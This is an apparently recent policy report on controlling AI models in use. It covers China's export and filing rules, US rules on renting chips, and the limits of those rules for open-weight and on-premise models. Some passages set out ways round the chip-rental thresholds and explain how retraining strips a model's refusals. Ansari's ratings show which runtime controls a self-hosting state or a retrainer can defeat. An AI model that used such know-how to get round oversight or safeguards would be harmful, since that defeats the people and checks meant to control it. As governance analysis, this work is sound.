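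Access through an API will fall outside the licensing rules, according to the spokesperson, who said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A Chinese company would therefore be exporting a restricted model if it installed the model on a customer's servers in Brazil, but not if it kept the model in China and answered the customer's requests over an API. Apps, websites and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device are also exempt. The exemption for devices is a little odd, since the weights of even a small model leave the country.

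The spokesperson was discussing the period after the catalogue takes effect, and did not expressly extend the exemption to the temporary registration duty. Ordinary API sales still probably need no registration, unless the ministry demands it by notice. A company could read an API contract as licensing technology "for use abroad", but the announcement's example is intellectual property licences, and an API customer normally receives only answers.

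China has taken nearly the opposite position to Lutnick's June order, which treated foreign use of a hosted model as an export. The Chinese position is easier for companies to apply and lets them keep selling AI services abroad, but it leaves them to deal with foreign customers who distil their models. The exemption, as the spokesperson described it, covers only restricted models, so it is unclear how the ministries would treat a foreign service built on a banned technology.

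### What registration gives the state

Registration gives the CAC information before launch, whereas the Garante and the European Commission had to request the same information from companies whose models were already in use. If the CAC finds a serious fault in a filed model, it can look up the registered apps that call the model and contact their operators through its local branches. The register lists apps, not their users, so the CAC could not use it to find a particular person without the operator's records.

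Testing before launch can also prevent some harm, whereas an order issued after harm has occurred can only prevent more of it. But a test covers only the version of the model that was tested. Under the standard, the company is expected to repeat the assessment in-house after a major update, so the state then depends on the company's judgement. CSET says in its introduction to the translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they replace their models.

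The cost of checking a model can be estimated from the standard. For a text model, people have to check at least 1,000 answers for prohibited content, 600 for refusals and 4,000 pieces of training data. At a minute each, that is about 93 hours of work, which is minor for a company that can afford to train a large model. Tracing the sources of the training data probably costs far more, and delays could too, since the Measures set no deadline for completing a filing. Companies that build apps on a filed model avoid most of these costs. This saves small firms money, but it also steers them towards developers who have already been through the process.

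The system is best suited to controlling content. A few model developers have to train their models to stay within what the state will accept, and hundreds of apps then inherit those limits. Critics of Chinese censorship object to that purpose, and the wording of the rules supports their concern, because a ban on "harming the nation's image" can cover accurate reporting of official abuses. This censorship can also be harder to notice than a deleted article, since a model trained to avoid a subject may give a fluent answer that shows no sign of what is missing. The tests for discrimination and privacy are easier to defend, and they would work just as well without the political ones.

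This focus on the public also explains the exemption for in-house use. Three lawyers at Han Kun, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), wrote in *平衡与发展* that the agencies added the exemption after public comments on the draft, and that it eased many companies' worries about using AI internally. A bank can give an unfiled model to 10,000 employees, although data protection law still applies. The exemption does little to weaken the state's control over what the public reads. It would make less sense in a system designed to stop cyberattacks, because an employee can misuse a powerful model as easily as a customer can.

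The filing system covers some models that run without a connection to the provider. Seven new services that run on phones completed filings in July and August 2026, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and three more followed in September and October. The standard requires users to activate such a service through official channels, and it requires the device to have a keyword filter and safety logs that it can upload when online or export locally. These rules work because a company supplies the model and its updates. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a laptop can leave out the filter and the logs.

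## US rules for renting AI chips through the cloud

A laptop can run only fairly small models, so companies that want to run or train larger ones often rent chips through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but it does not appear to have finalized the rule. Since November 19, 2026, a different US rule has limited the computing power that data centres abroad can supply to Chinese companies.

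A company that rents out chips knows who its customers are and how much computing they use, but normally doesn't see their prompts. If the chemistry tutoring firm rents eight Nvidia chips and installs a model it downloaded, it chooses which filters to run, if any.

A rule on chip rental can therefore depend on who the customer is and how much computing power they rent, but hardly on what they ask a model. Such a rule protects privacy better than storing everyone's prompts for 30 days. It is also much cruder, because billing records may be identical for a hospital that trains a model on X-rays and a group that trains one to write malware.

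### Checking who rents the chips

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies run bank-style checks on customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. The government would adjust this threshold as technology changed, so that ordinary developers stayed below it. Cloud companies would keep records on the customers above it and report those that looked high-risk.

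Egan and Heim thought this would give the government finer control than restrictions on chip sales. A chip is hard to take back once it has been delivered abroad, but a cloud company can decide exactly how much computing power a customer gets and can stop supplying it at any time. A government could then let a foreign university rent a few dozen chips while barring a weapons laboratory from renting any.

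This advantage is largest while the customer is training its model. Once training is finished, the customer can download the weights, and closing its account then has no effect on the model. Cloud companies would therefore need to check large customers before training starts or soon afterwards.

### The 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's proposal drew on two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rented American servers for an attack and disappeared before investigators could trace them. The second, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, added the training of large AI models as a concern.

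The proposal would have required every American IaaS company to run a customer identification programme. Companies would have had to ask all customers whether they were foreign, collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, and verify the identity of the customer and its owners. The proposal set no minimum rental size, so these rules would have covered a foreign student renting one small server as well as a foreign company renting 10,000 chips.

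Foreign resellers would have needed programmes of their own. If a reseller failed to run one, its American supplier would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. This is stricter than relying on contracts, because a supplier that kept serving the reseller after that would itself have broken the law.

Cloud companies would also have had to report, usually within 15 days, any foreign customer they knew was using their service to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. A cloud company could not have told from the load on its chips whether the finished model would be good at hacking, so it would have had to ask the customer or report every run above some size.

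In December 2024 Commerce was still expected to revise the plan, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. He did not revoke the 2021 order, which he had signed on the last full day of his first term. Commerce could therefore have finished the identification rules without the AI reports.

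### Why renting a chip did not count as an export

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but the restrictions covered shipments, so Chinese companies could still rent the same chips. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek, for example, got access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud services and other third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres, according to *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24.

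This was possible largely because the export-control agency BIS had placed rented computing capacity outside its rules in opinions from 2009 and 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer gets the results of a calculation, while the machine stays where it is. This distinction is sensible for rented web servers but much less so for AI chips, because a company that trains a model on rented chips ends up with the same model as if it had owned them.

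BIS closed part of the gap in November 2023, when it began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even if the company took delivery elsewhere. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that this still applied to foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary thus needed a licence to buy 1,000 chips but could rent 1,000 from a Malaysian company without one.

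On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items over the internet or through a cloud service. BIS could then require a licence for the rental, even if no one ships a chip.

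Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons are sponsoring the Senate version, S. 3519, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate does not appear to have passed it. If the Act has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire, and supporters would have to reintroduce it and get it through both chambers.

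### How the November 2026 rule works

In mid-November, before the Senate had acted, BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. An interim final rule applies before the public has had a chance to comment. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

Unusually, BIS does not seem to have written the rule. A BIS press release (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

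Under the rule, the new section 744.24 of the export regulations imposes conditions on the chip itself, without declaring that renting it out is an export. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, or passes it on abroad, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the rule by not asking how the chip will be used.

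Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, orders 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Beijing AI company. The seller needs a licence because of the Beijing customer. If the data centre instead planned to serve only Japanese customers, but agrees to rent chips to the Beijing company a year after they arrive, the data centre itself needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Section 744.24 relies on the fact that, under export law, a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country can count as a transfer.

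BIS applies the rule to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the 24 countries in its group D:5. These countries are under US arms embargoes and include China, Iran and North Korea. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes.

| Customer renting 1,000 H100s in Johor | Does the data centre need a licence? | Reason |
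|---|---|---|
| AI company in Beijing | Yes | Its headquarters are in China |
| The same company's Singapore subsidiary | Yes | Its ultimate parent is in China |
| Singapore start-up in which Tencent owns 30% | Probably not | A minority investor is not normally a parent |
| Singapore company owned by a Chinese citizen who lives there | Probably not | The test concerns headquarters, not the owner's nationality |
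| Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker | Unclear | The parent is German, but the subsidiary may have its own headquarters in Shanghai |
| Chinese online shop that uses the chips only to recommend products | No | BIS exempts commercial recommender systems |

BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. So the Johor data centre should find out about Tencent's 30% stake, and whether Tencent controls the start-up in some other way, before it relies on the third row.

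These checks are much more practical than the nationality checks that Lutnick's June order on Fable 5 would have required, because the Johor data centre only has to trace the ownership of a few large companies. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a customer with 1,000 H100s pays about $17.5 million a year, so the data centre can afford to have a lawyer spend a week investigating that customer's shareholders.

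The recommender exemption is harder to check. It suits companies like ByteDance, which needs many chips to choose videos for TikTok's users but also builds chatbots. A data centre can confirm that its customer is ByteDance far more easily than it can confirm what ByteDance is running. Usage patterns may offer some clues, but the data centre would have to examine the customer's code to be sure. In practice, it will probably rely on the customer's written assurance.

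### How much computing power counts

The licence requirement begins when a data centre supplies more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to the companies concerned. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832. A data centre would therefore exceed the threshold by supplying about 758 H100s.

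| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (2024) | about 36,000 | about 334 |

Data centres usually install these chips in servers of eight, so 758 H100s would need 95 servers. The Beijing company's 1,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. The Johor data centre could stay under the threshold by renting the company 750 instead.

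This is a small amount by the standards of the leading laboratories. The 2023 executive order set its main reporting threshold for AI training at 10^26 operations. At 40% of their maximum speed, a typical rate for a good training run, 757 H100s would take more than ten years to perform that many. But they could train a useful model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on chips that calculate about as fast as the H100. The same work would take 757 of them about five months.

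BIS limits the size of the installation, so a customer can get as much computation as it wants by using a smaller one for longer. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s in Johor for three years without triggering the rule. But companies compete to release models quickly, and a model that took three years to train would probably be out of date, which makes this gap less important. As chips improve, customers will reach the threshold with fewer of them unless BIS raises it. Reaching it already takes fewer than half as many B200s as H100s.

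BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres. Otherwise, an operator could build four halls with 700 H100s each and treat them as four separate data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The law firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

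It is less clear whether several customers' computing power should be added together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in Johor, neither exceeds the threshold, but together they do. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". Under the second reading, the data centre would have to keep a running total for all its Chinese customers and refuse any customer that would take it over the limit. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment to BIS on the threshold and on how computing power is added up.

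### Chips that were already in place

Many data centres were renting chips to large Chinese customers before the rule appeared. Those that want to continue have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a licence. BIS will review applications case by case. A data centre that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", meaning it may be unable to buy more American chips.

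This threat is probably effective, because a cloud company that can't buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors. But threatening to cut off new chips is different from declaring the existing service illegal. If a Malaysian company bought its chips lawfully in 2025 and has served the same Beijing customer ever since, it has not exported anything or changed how it uses the chips. BIS may therefore have chosen a penalty it can apply without proving that the company broke the law.

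In the rule, BIS also makes claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Wiley writes that before November, US export controls did not stop data centres from letting customers use chips remotely from places to which exporting the chips would have required a licence. If BIS accused a data centre of an earlier violation, the data centre could cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014. Its defence would be weaker if it had known that its customer was working for the Chinese military, because BIS warned in May 2025 about chips that support military and intelligence work.

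### The five countries and the end of the diffusion rule

The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. An earlier version would also have covered Norway and South Africa, according to iNews24. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor there must apply for one. Both must follow section 744.24 if they want a large Chinese customer.

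The rule formally repeals BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a broader system that never operated. The Biden administration published the framework in its last week, in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with generous exceptions for a small group of close allies and caps for most other countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

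The diffusion rule also dealt with chip rental. According to JD Supra, it would have required buyers in the favoured countries to certify, for certain transactions, that they would not pass computing power on to other places, including through IaaS. It exempted purchases of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each buyer (Faegre Drinker, 2025), or about 1,700 H100s, which is more than twice the new threshold. The comparison is rough because the old figure limited what a company could buy in a year, while the new one limits what a data centre can supply to certain customers.

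The new system seems easier to justify to most countries. Poland, an American ally, does not face the cap that the diffusion rule would have imposed, and section 744.24 applies to a Polish data centre only if it takes on a large Chinese customer. Singapore is worse off because it needs licences for chips that its own banks and universities will use.

BIS also removed category 4E091, which the diffusion rule had created for the private weights of certain advanced models. Without it, the export regulations have no separate entry for model weights. To serve Asian customers from a data centre in Tokyo, a developer has to copy its weights there, and the repeal lets it do so without a licence under that category. BIS could still restrict a particular developer by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June.

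### Whether selling a model's answers is covered

BIS requires a licence where a data centre provides "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to or for a Chinese company. A Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 chips might instead pay a foreign data centre for API access to a model that runs on them. It is uncertain whether the licence requirement covers this, and BIS does not appear to have said.

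The word "indirect" and the phrase "to or for" could support a broad reading that covers token sales. If a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s and uses them all day to answer one Beijing customer's requests, the chips are arguably working for that customer. BIS also says it wants to restrict computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models. If BIS ignored token sales completely, a data centre could host the Beijing customer's own model, charge by the token and claim that it was no longer renting out chips.

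One argument for a narrow reading is that an ordinary API customer does not control any computing power. The customer can't install its own software or train a model from scratch, and it shares the chips with thousands of others. BIS's old position on hosted software also supports a narrow reading, and Wiley concludes that the new rule limits that position without entirely overturning it.

Whether a provider needs a licence probably depends on how much control the customer has. A data centre operator that reserves 1,000 chips for a Chinese company to run its own model should assume that it needs one, however it describes the service on the bill. A provider that sells a Chinese company answers from a shared model has a good argument that it doesn't. The case is less clear when the customer reserves part of a data centre to run the provider's model, and a cautious provider would ask BIS first.

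Even if BIS counted shared APIs, few customers would reach the threshold. At an illustrative rate of 1,000 tokens a second per H100, a customer would have to use about 65 billion tokens a day to keep 758 H100s busy. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Chinese laboratories would total 32 billion tokens at 2,000 tokens each, or about half a day's output from those chips. A limit on computing capacity would therefore do almost nothing to stop distillation, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's bans on Chinese customers or on copying would still matter.

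### Early effects

At least one company has restricted both chip rental and token sales. In early December Bitdeer, a Singapore company that mines bitcoin and rents out AI chips, announced that it had blocked connections from D:5 countries to its "GPU and Token services". It also tightened identity checks for all customers, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules*. Bitdeer cited US export controls in general, so it may not have been responding to the November rule alone.

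Blocking by network address is a poor match for that rule. It excludes a Beijing student who wants to rent one chip, which BIS would not require a licence for, but lets through a Beijing company's Singapore office, which is the kind of customer BIS is worried about. Bitdeer's identity checks are more relevant if it uses them to look for parent companies. The address block may still appeal to a small cloud company because it is cheap and easy to show to an inspector.

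Lenders reacted faster than most data centres. On November 25 Bloomberg reported that banks and funds had slowed or paused financing for Asian projects that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg report, which named four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion that had met delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, but reported no cancellations. Banks have started to ask for export-control clauses before they lend. A data centre that wants such a loan may therefore have to satisfy both BIS and its bank about its customers.

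Governments in the region have avoided openly opposing the rule. Singapore said it was studying the details, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). Huxiu reported that Indonesia had promised to enforce the rule and that Malaysia was considering a law requiring data centres to disclose their operators and the chips they import. These governments have reason to cooperate, because BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

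### Who pays for the rule

Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new data centres in South-East Asia, with Malaysia hit hardest, according to iNews24's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026). *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) argues that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, and modern ones do usually have thousands of chips. But a data centre outside the five listed countries can avoid needing a licence by keeping its Chinese customers small, so the cost to it depends on how many large customers it can find elsewhere. Finding them may be difficult in South-East Asia because, as Garcia Herrero notes, Chinese companies dominate the rental market there.

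Chinese companies will also pay more or develop their models more slowly, which is the rule's purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips. Restricting purchases but not rentals makes little sense if the United States wants to limit Chinese AI developers' access to computing power.

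However, a drawback of the rule follows from Egan and Heim's argument. A foreign cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer that rents chips in Johor, and the US government can press it to do so, but neither can cut off a customer that runs chips in its own building in Shanghai. If the rule leads Chinese companies to buy more chips of their own, American or Chinese, the United States will lose some of the control that renting allowed.

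US policy on chip sales makes this more likely. In January 2026 BIS set conditions under which Nvidia can get a licence to sell some advanced chips to China, including the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of that product's US sales. The buyer must also check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. So a Chinese company may be applying to rent H100s in Malaysia while a competitor gets permission to install H200s in China. The two policies don't strictly contradict each other, since both require a licence, but a government that trusts a Chinese buyer to check who uses its chips has less reason to distrust a Malaysian data centre.

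### How far BIS can enforce it

BIS can impose civil fines of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to Huxiu. If H100s cost $30,000 each, 758 of them would cost about $23 million, so the fine could reach $45 million. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and BIS can also bar a company from trading in American goods.

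To impose any of these, BIS has to find out who is using the chips. It can ask a Malaysian data centre for its customer records, but it can't easily inspect them without the Malaysian government's help. A shell company in Dubai could rent 1,000 chips and pass the access on to Beijing. BIS counts indirect supply, so this would be illegal if the data centre knew or had good reason to suspect it. The data centre might notice that the shell company has no employees, or that its engineers always connect from China, but an experienced front company would avoid both mistakes.

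A Chinese company could also rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres, or 7,500 in total. This would not help much with training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and links between distant sites are slow. It would work well for running a finished model, since each site can answer requests on its own. If the company balanced its workload across the ten sites, they would seem to fit the description of linked data centres, but each operator would know about only its own 750 chips. BIS would need reports from all ten to notice the total. A register of large customers would be a better remedy than a lower threshold, which would burden every data centre.

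The rules leave a larger gap for chips inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, and an H100 that Nvidia sells to a cloud company in Virginia has not left the country. So a Beijing company that rents 1,000 chips there seems to fall outside the new section, although other export controls and sanctions may still apply. The 2024 proposal would have made the Virginia company identify this customer and report a large training run, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence.

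## What API control cannot reach: open-weight and on-premise models

The new US rule on chip rental applies only to rentals of hundreds of chips or more, but DeepSeek's R1 model runs on eight. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025 as a chatbot app, an API and a free download. Within two weeks, Microsoft and Amazon were also offering it on their clouds. The controls on R1 therefore varied greatly depending on how users accessed it.

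### One model, four routes

DeepSeek runs R1 behind its app and API, so it has the usual controls of a hosted service, including an output filter in the app. When users asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, the app sometimes deleted R1's answer after it had started to appear.

Microsoft and Amazon run DeepSeek's R1 on their own clouds and set the rules for its use there. Microsoft, for instance, put a content filter on R1 by default. DeepSeek cannot read their cloud customers' requests or close those customers' accounts. An order against DeepSeek, such as the one Italy's data protection authority issued in January 2025, therefore doesn't stop an Italian company from using R1 through Microsoft.

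People who download DeepSeek's R1 model get the weights without the app's filter. DeepSeek also trained the model itself to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, but in February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to discuss them and published the new version. Many people would welcome that change, but retraining can also remove a model's refusal to write malware.

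| Route | Who runs R1 | Who can read the requests | Who can cut a user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek | DeepSeek and the business that built the product | Either of them |
| American cloud service | Microsoft or Amazon | The cloud company and its customer | Either of them |
| Download | The user | The user | Nobody, unless the user rents the machine |

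DeepSeek can change what it offers through its app and API whenever it likes. In August 2025 it replaced R1 with a newer model in both, but anyone who had downloaded R1 could keep using it. The file is about 671 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive and takes an hour and a half to copy over a fast connection. DeepSeek doesn't know who has a copy, and its licence lets people modify R1, pass it on and distil it.

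Once a model's weights are public, its developer can do very little to withdraw them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

### Who can run these models

The main hardware requirement is memory. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. DeepSeek published most of them at one byte each, so the weights take up about 671 GB. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory (8 × 141 GB), which leaves about 457 GB for the conversations in progress. Eight of the older H100s have only 640 GB, which is slightly too little.

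R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters to produce each token. This makes it faster, but the server must still hold all the parameters in memory because the next token may require different ones.

The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). 问舟 calculates in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) that the weights would take up 5,600 GB at two bytes per parameter and about 1,400 GB at half a byte. Storing parameters in fewer bits reduces accuracy, though often only slightly.

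Even the smaller version is too big for eight H200s, but eight of Nvidia's newer B300s have 2,304 GB of memory (288 GB each). *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, includes an eight-chip setup for the half-byte version of K3. Moonshot trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro.

An ordinary gaming computer can run only much smaller models, such as Qwen3.8-27B. This model got more than 13,000 likes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in its first month, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Its 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 GB at half a byte each, so they fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

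| Model | One byte per parameter | Half a byte per parameter | A machine that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 671 GB | about 336 GB | One server with eight H200s, at one byte |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | One server with eight B300s, at half a byte |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | One 24 GB gaming card, at half a byte |

An eight-chip server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a university, a medium-sized company or a successful criminal group can afford. Renting is much cheaper for a short job. At an illustrative $5 per chip per hour, eight chips cost $40 an hour. However, the strongest open models are becoming harder to run at home. A year earlier, the 4-bit version of Kimi K2 Thinking still fitted on eight H200s, according to Moonshot AI's instructions.

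Models that can run on a single gaming graphics card are less capable than the best models available. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models small enough for such a card matched the best models from a year or less earlier (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

### How far behind open models are

Controls on hosted models are most useful while open models can't do the same things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long that period lasts. Raschka compared the day each major open model's weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time.

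R1 was 130 days behind at its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the model that had already reached the same score, when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model is released, so release-day figures make open models look closer than they usually are.

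Customers who avoid Chinese models are further behind. On December 3 the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026, using its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on those with private questions. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to performance on new tasks.

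Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the best open models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The lag had been six to ten months in the institute's tests between January and September 2025.

| Measurement | Lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days | Overall ability, best open model on one day |
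| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | Overall ability, average since January |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | about 4.4 months | Length of tasks |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 | 4–7 months | Hacking |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Hacking |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months | Public benchmarks |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months | Private benchmarks |

All of these compare release dates. A closed model may have existed inside a company for months before its release, so the gap between what the laboratories have and what anyone can download is wider.

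The lag gives vetted defenders a head start of perhaps six months, but models behind the frontier can already do serious damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Account checks cannot prevent this if attackers run the model themselves, so browser makers would have to deliver their fixes faster.

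Closed models can also provide less protection than the lag suggests. As Goemans and colleagues point out, someone can partly make up for a weaker model by using more computation on each problem. This helps most with tasks like finding software flaws, where an attacker can make many attempts and test each result.

### What Ansari's ratings show about self-hosting

Ansari's September 2026 review covers 20 ways to govern a model while it is in use. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens. Seven provide evidence that can be checked, such as signed records of an AI agent's actions. The other seven enforce limits, for example through filters and account suspensions.

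Ansari first rated each control's readiness on a four-point scale. Fifteen of the 20 were "currently deployable", meaning a major provider already had the underlying technology in commercial use. Two needed two or three more years of engineering, two needed five to ten years of research, and one was speculative. When the evidence was mixed, he chose the more cautious rating.

The first rating does not account for who is trying to defeat the control, so Ansari also rated all 20 controls against four kinds of opponent: the model's developer, the company running the service, its users, and people who retrain the model. He considered each at three levels of resources. The table shows how many controls he found adequate against two of these kinds of opponent.

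| Opponent's resources | Controls adequate against a user | Controls adequate against the company running the service |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last column matters most for downloaded models, because someone who runs R1 on their own server is both the user and the company running the service. Against a state in that position, Ansari rated 17 controls inadequate and three partly effective: rate limits, signed records and attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running. Even these ratings seem generous for a state with its own data centre. He reasons that a service must use a provider's platform, and so accept its rate limits, to reach commercial scale, but an intelligence agency doesn't need commercial scale.

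Ansari rated output filtering inadequate against anyone with at least medium resources who retrains a model, because retraining can remove the controls inside it. The rating does not count separate filters that a platform runs, so it applies better to a model on a home computer than to one on a cloud service.

The ratings are one researcher's judgements, based mostly on what companies wrote in their documentation in May 2026. A second person rated the readiness of seven controls and agreed exactly on five, which gives a score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The score falls to 0.53 if near misses count as full disagreements, and seven controls are too few for a firm conclusion. The second person rated only readiness, so the ratings of how well controls work against opponents are Ansari's alone. He also admits that one of these ratings may be too generous.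 He rated reports of a model's test results as adequate for catching someone who has retrained the model, although that person could skip the test or submit another model's results.

The exact counts could therefore easily change, but the pattern is more reliable because it follows from how the controls work. Most of the controls depend on a company that honestly runs the model for someone else, and a self-hosted model has no such company.

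### Closed models on the customer's own machines

Banks, armies and intelligence agencies may want to use a closed model without sending their data to its developer. Google sells its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres, including sites with no internet connection. In 2024 Microsoft set up GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud isolated from the internet. In such arrangements the developer still chooses its customers, but it can no longer see most of what they do with the model.

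The simplest protection is a contract. It can ban certain uses, forbid copying, allow audits and require the customer to delete the model when the contract ends. If the customer breaks these terms, the developer can sue or stop supplying updates, but only if it discovers the breach. An auditor who visits once a year will see only the logs the customer has kept.

A licence key gives the developer some technical control because the model's software stops working without a valid one. If the software contacts the developer every day, the developer can switch the model off within a day and may learn how heavily the customer uses it. A disconnected site needs a key with an expiry date, which someone has to bring in on a disk or device. If the developer discovers misuse on day 10 of a 90-day key, the customer can keep using the model for another 80 days. A shorter key would reduce this delay, but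 an army is unlikely to accept a system that stops working because a new key arrives late.

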